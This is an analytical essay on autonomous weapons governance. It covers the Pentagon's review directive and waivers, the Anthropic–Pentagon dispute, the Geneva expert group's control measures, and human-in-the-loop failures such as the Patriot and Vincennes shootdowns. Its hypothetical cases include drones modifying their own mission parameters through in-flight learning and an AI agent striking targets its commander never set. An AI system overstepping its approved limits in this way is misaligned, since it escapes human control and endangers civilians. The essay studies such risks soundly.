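Before development, the Army would have to show that the drone is designed to stop searching after thirty minutes and stay inside its 20 square kilometres. If jamming left the drone unable to determine its position, it would have to break off or get input from an operator, and without a radio link it could only break off. The Army would also have to account for risks to anything that isn't a target, like the old T-72 outside the museum or the bus beside a real target. The directive lets it do this through a combination of the weapon's design and planned use, so the Army could leave the software as it is and propose to use the drone only in open country. It would also need a test plan that allowed for an enemy using wooden tanks as decoys.

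Two or three years later, the Army would return with results. It would have to show that trained operators understood what the drone could and couldn't do, and that they could tell from the screen which steps they had to perform. If the drone mistook a type of excavator for a T-72 tank, programmers would have to be able to correct the error quickly.

The directive contains no numerical thresholds for risk or reliability, so it gives the reviewers no limit on how often the drone may be wrong. One of the under secretaries oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive adds that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never attacking anything. If the drone hit the wrong object once in thirty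 attacks, the three officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The reviewers would count the T-72 that arrived at 14:20 as a success, because the commander meant to destroy any enemy T-72s that appeared. They would count the museum piece as a failure, even though the software had matched it correctly. On this point the Pentagon's test resembles the Delft philosophers' tracking condition, except that it depends only on what commanders and operators intended, not on whether they had good reasons.

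Approval covers the weapon the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt a different vehicle or in towns, and the change was substantial, the drone would have to go through both stages again. A commander could not make that change alone, since she must use the weapon as approved.

### Waivers and the changes of 2023

The Army could avoid the review in a war through a waiver. Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense for one in cases of "urgent military need". The one-sentence rule doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it.

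The waiver can lift the three approvals and the checks in the table, but not the general requirement of human judgment or the armed services' separate duty to have lawyers review their weapons. The Army would still have to build a drone that allowed for appropriate human judgment, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that it had done so.

Much of this procedure goes back to 2012, and the core of the directive did not change in 2023, according to the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The announcement attributed the update to new technology, a changed security environment and a reorganisation of the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions included the flowchart, a working group that advises on reviews, and the department's ethical principles for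 AI, one of which requires the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Experts told the outlet that these additions made a vague process workable without imposing major new limits on development.

Two smaller changes gave the military services more freedom. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted defensive weapons only if they protected bases or platforms with people in them, and the 2023 version added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets after losing its radio link, but the 2023 version omits that sentence. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to find another truck when jamming cuts its link would now presumably count as autonomous and need senior approval.

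### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Critics object that an army can call almost any level of judgment appropriate. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the standard has lacked a clear definition. If the Army considered one officer's decision enough to release a thousand drones for a week, a reviewer who disagreed would have no definition to cite. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

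Supporters of a flexible standard usually cite missile defence. If a person had to approve every shot, a crew under attack could lose their ship. But a minimum low enough for the ship's gun, such as having a sailor switch it on and watch, would be far too low for a drone over a town. This is a good argument against setting one minimum for every weapon, but a poor one against setting separate minimums for different groups of weapons. The Pentagon already divides weapons into suitable groups when it exempts supervised defensive systems from review.

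The directive also sets more of a minimum than its critics suggest. It requires an interface that operators can understand and clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and a weapon must stop or ask for input when it can't stay within its limits. But those limits are whatever the commander intends. A month-long hunt across a province would meet this requirement as well as a half-hour hunt in a valley, if she intended it to last a month. Article 36 similarly worried about how far armed forces could stretch the word "attack". The law of war would still restrain the commander, but the word "appropriate" would add little further restraint in this case.

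The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the Pentagon's standard and review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them, and would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The department would also have to record failures and near misses.

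Read strictly, the bill would set the minimum that critics say is missing, because the directive treats supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that loses contact after launch could hardly comply. The committee probably didn't mean to go that far, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's only outright ban is on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final version.

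Any standard of this kind depends on people to test the weapons. The bill would give much of that work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which already oversees test standards under the directive. The department's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reported. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

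A Congressional Research Service briefing quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who conceded that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to press reports summarised in the briefing, the Pentagon became concerned when Anthropic asked how the department was using Claude. Officials feared that the company might later try to limit their use of the model.

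On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March, but an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay on 8 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

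The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. The two sides were arguing about a possible future use, and the directive explains why the contract's wording mattered so much to both. Autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, and the directive allows them after a review, so Anthropic would have accepted them by accepting "all lawful purposes". A clause promising compliance with the directive would not have helped the company much, because the directive does not require a person in the loop. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary can partly waive it.

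The directive does not use the term "fully autonomous", but the Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no human in or on the loop. If the contract had used the directive's broader definition of an autonomous weapon, Anthropic's limit would also have covered human-supervised guns that defend ships. Otherwise, the parties would have needed their own definition.

The Pentagon and Anthropic might have agreed about reliability. The directive requires evidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and three officials reviewing a drone run by Claude could have reached Amodei's conclusion. The main disagreement was about who decides. The Pentagon has the stronger claim to decide how the country fights because it answers to elected leaders. Its testers can also examine the whole weapon, while the company may see only its own model.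 But the directive also requires that the relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", and many of the people who best understand a commercial language model work for its supplier.

On paper, the June memorandum settled the question in the government's favour. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, read it as a response to the dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, noted that the memorandum makes the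 military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI.

American diplomats had avoided the word "control" in Geneva, but the memorandum also requires the military's AI to be "controllable" and the Pentagon to make its new directive consistent with that policy. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A commander can exercise appropriate judgment about a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch, but the drone might not meet this definition unless the Pentagon decides that correcting the software before the next flight is enough.

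## Control measures in the Geneva text

Paragraph 36 of the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 lists what states can do to keep an autonomous weapon under control, such as limiting the area it searches or making sure that someone can switch it off. With this list, the group tried to avoid disputes such as whether a drone that nobody can reach after launch is controllable, which depends on what counts as correcting it. Checking whether a drone stayed inside 20 square kilometres is much easier than checking whether anyone's control over it was meaningful. The list is shorter than the one delegates had provisionally accepted in December 2025, and most of the cuts were made in the final week.

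### The order of two nouns

In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The phrase was a compromise between American diplomats, who preferred "judgment", and campaigners, who wanted "control". "Context-appropriate" allowed different standards for a ship's gun and a drone over a town.

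In September 2025, Pakistan's delegate suggested a way to distinguish judgment from control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Judgment means answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on those answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method. The commander who cancelled the warehouse strike when a bus stopped outside used both, since she judged the harm excessive and could still call off the bomb.

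For the final debates, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, moved context into a separate paragraph and reversed the nouns, so that the text required "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Israel's delegate welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript. She said the old wording encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over a system, whereas people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep armed forces within the law. For example, a drone that turns back at the edge of its search area is controlled by a boundary that a person set earlier, even though nobody is exercising control at that moment.

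Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted the old order back. 한겨레21 reports that they worried "control" without "human" could come to mean control by the machine. The change probably matters less than they feared, because the same paragraph said that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". Greece's delegate accepted the new order for that reason, but Bangladesh's delegate warned that "indirectly" should not make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

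Ireland's delegate wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence. The ICRC's representative agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. A commander who confines her drone to a valley has some control over its effects without steering it.

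Governments that had resisted "human control" therefore got a phrase that doesn't contain those exact words. The other side kept "control" as a requirement, and the United States accepted it. Human Rights Watch reads the result as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control as well as human judgment. According to the UN transcript, Turkey's delegate gave a much weaker reading before the adoption, saying that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

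### What each measure prevents

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists four kinds of measures in the then-current draft. All four were already in the December text, which also had a fifth.

| December 2025 draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with regard for ethics | The group cut the reference to ethics |
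| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The group cut the number of engagements |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Apparently in the text on Friday afternoon, but missing from the published report according to 한겨레21 |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Not among the reported deletions |
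| The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | The restriction to military objects was gone by July |

Because a legal assessment is required, a state can't treat the software's classification as the legal decision. If a drone matches an object to the shape of a T-72, a person must still have considered whether attacking such objects in that place would be lawful. The December wording doesn't specify when, so a commander could make the assessment at 13:55, before launching the drone, and it would have to cover the tank that arrived at 14:20. The measure therefore fits the ICRC's view that people can assess a class of strikes in advance, but it doesn't settle whether they can do so well enough.

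The operational limits prevent open-ended searches for targets, and each reduces a different risk. Limiting target types stops the drone from attacking ambulances, if it recognises them. Limiting the duration restricts how out of date the commander's information can become, and limiting the area restricts which civilians the drone might endanger.

Capping the number of engagements limits the damage from a fault. Suppose the commander has a launcher with 24 missiles instead of a drone with one warhead, and the recognition software mistakes a common tractor for a T-72. Five tanks and eighteen tractors pass through her 20 square kilometres in half an hour. If she has authorised five engagements, the launcher destroys at most five objects. Without that limit, it could destroy all 23 while staying within its area and time and attacking only what it classified as tanks. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt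 and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements. The ICRC's representative said it did not merely duplicate the reference to the scale of an operation, and this example suggests that the representative was right.

None of the limits comes with a figure. The ICRC's representative pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration, and that the word "can" in some measures meant only that users had to be able to do the things listed. The representative was arguing against weakening the measures further, but these points also show how little the measures require. A month-long search across a province could satisfy both them and the American directive.

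Delegations disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC held that states must take all the measures, though the details vary. Canada's delegate thought that the measures depend on context, are not existing obligations, and need not all be applied together. Bangladesh's delegate complained that expressions like "can limit" and "include inter alia" risked turning essential safeguards into options. On Thursday afternoon, Stop Killer Robots feared that states could treat the measures as an "optional menu", according to the United Nations transcript.

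Thursday's draft also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on context. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this turned a legal duty into an operational preference and could excuse unmonitored attacks whenever the fighting was intense. The duty of precautions also uses the word "feasible", but it requires attackers to do "everything feasible", which means as much as they can. The draft's wording is easier to read as requiring only what is convenient.

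Deactivation keeps a weapon from remaining active after its mission has ended, as old mines do for decades. It also rules out one feature of the unacceptable systems China described in 2018, that they cannot be stopped. Under the December draft, states could ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" give it a way to destroy or disable itself. The second option is sensible for a drone that may lose its radio link, because a timer still works when a stop order can't get through. But a timer set for 14:30 would not protect the passengers of a bus that pulls up beside the target at 14:25. A state could satisfy this measure with a timer alone, even if nobody could stop the weapon before the timer ran out.

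### Changing its own orders

The measure on mission parameters came closest in the Geneva text to a rule about a machine's goals. Mission parameters are the limits people set on an operation, including what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that these "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. According to 한겨레21, the June version also covered target parameters and required a person to make or approve any substantial change.

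According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch replaced "substantially" with a form of "material" on Thursday because he found "unhelpful ambiguity" in the older term. "Material" is not obviously clearer, but lawyers often use it for a change that would have affected someone's decision. That usage suggests a workable test, in which a change is material if the commander might have refused to launch the weapon on the new terms.

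The T-72 drone can illustrate how the rule would work:

- The drone flies around a storm and searches the valley in a different order. It has changed its route but not its parameters, so the rule does not apply.
- It finds no tank by 14:30 and keeps looking until 15:00. It has extended its own mission, which the rule forbids unless a person approves.
- In fog, it lowers the match it needs before attacking from 90 to 70 per cent. Its order still specifies T-72s, but it will now attack objects that it would have ignored in clear weather.
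- Its software goes on learning in flight, and after seeing fuel trucks beside tanks it begins to attack the trucks. Nobody has rewritten the order, but the weapon has a new kind of target.

The December draft covered the truck case by mentioning real-time machine learning, but the fog case is harder. If the threshold counts as an internal setting and not a parameter, the rule does not cover a change to it, even though that change could matter more to a passing farmer than another half-hour of searching. The material test works better here, because a commander who approved a 90 per cent threshold might well have refused one of 70 per cent.

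For this drone, the target profile and the limits together determine what counts as success. The rule lets the machine choose how to succeed but not change what counts as success. An inspector can apply the rule without finding out what the machine wants or understands, by comparing the parameters a person approved at launch with those in force when the weapon fired, provided the weapon records both.

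That comparison is less useful when the order is broad. An AI agent in charge of a brigade's drones, told to keep a bridge closed until dawn, might decide to destroy a store of pontoons ten kilometres away. If nobody had set an area or a list of targets, the agent would not have changed any parameter, though the commander might be appalled. The rule determines who may change the limits but not how wide they can be, so it depends on the measure that requires limits.

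Turkey's reading raises a similar problem. Its delegate said on Friday that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including functions for self-protection and navigation. The general point is hard to dispute, since any autonomous weapon must do some things by itself within its parameters. Navigation is also fairly harmless. Self-protection may be less so, depending on whether it means dodging a missile or destroying the launcher. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack tanks and anything that threatens it. If the software mistakes a police car's radio for a jammer, the car becomes a target, even though the commander didn't list cars and the drone's parameters haven't changed.

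It is unclear how much of the rule remains. Turkey's delegate spoke before the group had finished. In den Bosch then suggested stopping the clock and reconvening at 7:30 in the evening, and the meeting lasted into the early hours of 5 September. 한겨레21 compared the published report with the June draft and lists the rule among the deletions. Human Rights Watch does not mention the rule in its account of what the text lost. The magazine's comparison is more detailed, so the group probably deleted the rule that night or reworded it heavily. If the group deleted it, Turkey recorded an interpretation of a provision that no longer exists.

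### What the final week removed

Under the December text, states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception much like the one in the treaty banning cluster munitions. This became paragraph 34 of the July draft.

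In den Bosch removed the paragraph on Thursday 3 September. He said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that "should" would have been worse because it risked presenting states' existing duties as recommendations. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, the Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand, Chile and Germany expressed regret or concern, but none of them blocked the report over the removal. Cuba's delegate said that most of the room had supported the paragraph, and Germany's ambassador said for the record that his country still considered these issues an integral part of any negotiation.

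The deletion matters because the remaining prohibitions cover only use. A state could build a weapon too indiscriminate for any lawful attack and sell it abroad, and the text would apply only when the buyer fired it. Other treaties and a state's own weapons review might stop the sale, but not every state is bound by them. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed a simpler paragraph that afternoon, under which states should refrain from making or transferring systems whose use the text already prohibited. Armenia and India were also worried that lawful weapons might be diverted to others, which the draft did not cover.

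The group also dropped a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". According to 한겨레21, Israel wanted to keep only "limit". Its delegate argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment based on available information and doesn't make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required compliance with the law. Austria's delegate was baffled, since the provision had been in the text for a long time without objection.

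Israel's argument seems weaker, because a ban that applies only "as required by IHL" cannot be stricter than IHL. The American argument is better legally, but a rule that repeats existing law can still be useful if it is easier to apply. Under the deleted paragraph, an inspector could have asked a commander before launch where the weapon's effects would end, and a commander who could not answer would have failed the test.

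Several smaller cuts also weakened the control measures. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version omits design and development as well as the requirements of predictability and explainability. 한겨레21 reports that the text also dropped a duty to review later modifications that affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Without that duty, an army could get legal approval for a drone that needs an operator's confirmation and then remove that requirement in a software update, though the general law on weapons reviews might still require another review.

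Human Rights Watch also found that the text now refers only to IHL and no longer to international law as a whole. Bangladesh's delegate had wanted the broader reference because human rights law, criminal law and the rules on state responsibility may apply to the same attack. Israel's delegate feared it would bring in obligations from other fields of law. A week later, In den Bosch described the text slightly more broadly than Human Rights Watch had. He told a preparatory committee that the requirement of control and human judgment was meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. Britain had suggested nearly the same phrase as a compromise.

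On Thursday the American delegate had described the remaining work as largely technical. States belong to different treaties, he said, so the text had to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, made a related reservation on Friday, saying it understands "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already has. These are fair concerns about a document that mixes existing law with new proposals. But they explain the deletion of ethics and the dispute over "shall" better than they explain the removal of the limit on engagements. That limit was one of several practical measures and could have remained as a recommendation.

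### Two rules the ICRC wanted

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

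The organisation gave three reasons. First, it found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. A soldier can surrender in a second by raising both hands, and a machine that misses the gesture could kill someone the law protects. Second, police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Third, experience with other weapons suggests that armed groups and criminals would obtain and misuse them.

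The ICRC's other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, use or purpose, meaning their intended future use. A bridge may qualify by location, and the warehouse full of shells qualified by use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. The bus is a lawful target when the commander activates the weapon, but it has returned to civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.

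A pilot might notice that a bus's status has changed, but a weapon that recognises only the shape of the bus will not. Restricting such weapons to objects whose status seldom changes, such as tanks, would partly make up for the lack of a final human check. Even an object's nature is not a perfect guide, since an old T-72 displayed outside a museum is a tank but no longer a military target.

States that consider existing law sufficient argue that IHL already covers the case of the bus. It forbids attacking the bus once it is a civilian object again, and the duty of precautions requires the commander to allow for the possibility that its status has changed. If she can't, she must not send the weapon. Russia's delegate went further in September and told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce harm. On that view, a blanket restriction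 might force an army to use a cruder weapon against the warehouse. It would also place a heavier burden on armies whose enemies travel in pickup trucks, because those enemies offer few targets that are military by nature.

The ICRC acknowledged that its proposed rules go beyond existing IHL, so their absence from the law does not refute the proposal. The disagreement is about whether commanders will judge such cases well enough one at a time. With the bus, a commander must estimate how long it will keep carrying soldiers, and if she is wrong, nobody may be able to stop the strike. A fixed rule would remove that guess but would also prohibit some lawful attacks, including sensible ones. That tradeoff looks reasonable for buses and vans, whose use can change within minutes, but less so for a large ammunition depot that has been in the same place for a year.

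The ban on targeting people is harder to justify by existing law, because soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets. Soldiers can surrender almost anywhere, so there are few places where an opponent could call the ban unnecessary because surrender is unlikely. Where surrender is likely, the opponent could say that a weapon unable to recognise it is already unlawful. The ban also would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender from inside. A T-72 has a crew of three, but a drone that hunts for the tank's shape has the target profile of a vehicle, not a person.

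Human Rights Watch supported a ban on targeting people but told the experts on 1 September that such changes could wait for negotiations. Two days later, In den Bosch summarized his revised draft without mentioning either of the ICRC's additions.

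## Whether human approval amounts to control in practice

Most of the measures in the Geneva text depend on a person who assesses, limits or stops an attack. That person's influence depends partly on where the armed forces put them and on what they can see and do from there.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers distinguish three arrangements. A person is in the loop if the weapon fires only after they approve the engagement, on the loop if it fires by itself unless they stop it, and out of the loop if it fires and nobody can intervene. If the operator falls asleep, the weapon doesn't fire in the first arrangement and keeps firing in the second. In the third, it fires whether or not the operator is awake.

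A Phalanx gun in automatic mode has its crew on the loop, while the drone searching for T-72s has nobody in or on the loop once it loses its radio link. The GGE's definition covers both, but it generally excludes weapons that need someone's approval to fire.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, treats the arrangements as regions on a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. In his experience, developers and users thought that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" satisfied the Pentagon's old requirement of "positive human control".

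### When approval is a judgment

Suppose that software proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. Three officers review the list in different ways.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Rejects every fifth target without looking | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Checks each target against other evidence | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 (about 2%) |

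The second officer refuses twice as often as the third but doesn't improve the choice of targets. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share c of the wrong proposals and a share r of the right ones. The review makes a strike more likely to be correct only if c is larger than r. This test is close to the Delft philosophers' tracking condition, because it concerns whether the reviewer would have answered differently if the target had been wrong.

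Nobody can calculate c during a war, since that requires knowing which targets were wrong. The approval rate is a poor substitute, because an officer who approves 99 per cent of proposals may be careless or may be using software that is right 99 per cent of the time. A more useful test is whether the officer had evidence that didn't come from the machine, and enough time and authority to act on it.

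### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for an enemy missile.

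In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. They had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

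The British board of inquiry found several contributory causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

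It isn't entirely clear which mode the battery was using. In the British account the crew launched the missile, but Hawley traces both of that year's shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". The mode may not have mattered much, because a crew that fires whenever a certain symbol appears does roughly what the automatic mode would have done.

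After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted to double-check before each launch. They left the system in automatic but kept the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker guided it to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

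The standby rule had put the director in the loop, since no launcher could fire without his order, but he approved the shot without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, so the two shootdowns were about one error in 20,000 flights. But enemy missiles were so rare that, as Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 American Patriot engagements. An operator could therefore have learned, correctly, that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, and still have faced a nearly one-in-five chance, when firing, that the target was friendly. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with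 such limited training, and criticised the emphasis on "rote drills".

### The Vincennes in 1988

People can also make mistakes by not looking at what the machine shows them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield also used by military aircraft. An operator linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from a plane on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor, working in a dark control room and needing to account for a time-zone difference, then looked for the flight in the published schedule and reported that there was none. The crew mistook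 the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. In that last stretch, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his display showed it climbing steadily. The officer the captain relied on for the air picture could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the reports on and later told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them".

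General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. *The Vicennes incident* examines a more mundane possibility, that the crew mixed up the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft.

Crist thought that the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because the aircraft was closing on the ship, hadn't answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Either way, the captain was fully in the loop. He had already delayed firing once, and his approval was a real but mistaken judgment based on the information he had.

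A computer would not have misread its own altitude data, as supporters of automation could point out. But Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so it wouldn't have recognized this one as an airliner either.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students doing a simulated flight task missed events that a usually reliable aid failed to flag. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a machine that performs better than they do.

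Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested people on a task much closer to the Patriot crew's. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave a recommendation, which was correct about half the time. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

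People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. There were two possible answers and the advice was wrong as often as it was right, so it could contradict them in only about half of those rounds. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser had endorsed, people followed the advice in nearly half of the disagreements.

When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching depended on how much people knew about AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and making the task harder raised it by 3.5 points.

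These figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse, so they are not error rates. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, little better than guessing, so it was sensible of them to defer to an adviser they believed to be well tested.

Training may make soldiers respond differently from the public on such a task, although Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference. The Army had taught Patriot crews, for example, to trust a particular machine. The AI in the experiment gave only a verdict, whereas software built on current language models can also give reasons. Those reasons could help a reviewer spot a mistake, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

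### Software that only recommends

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets, and a person then decides which to attack. Most definitions of autonomous weapons therefore exclude these systems, although they may influence many more strikes than autonomous weapons do.

The best-known allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

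The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's account, not from an inquiry.

If the account is accurate, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could have caught some mistakes, such as flagging a woman who was carrying a militant's phone. But it couldn't have caught the flagging of a male teacher who had the same name as a militant, so c was zero for mistakes of that kind.

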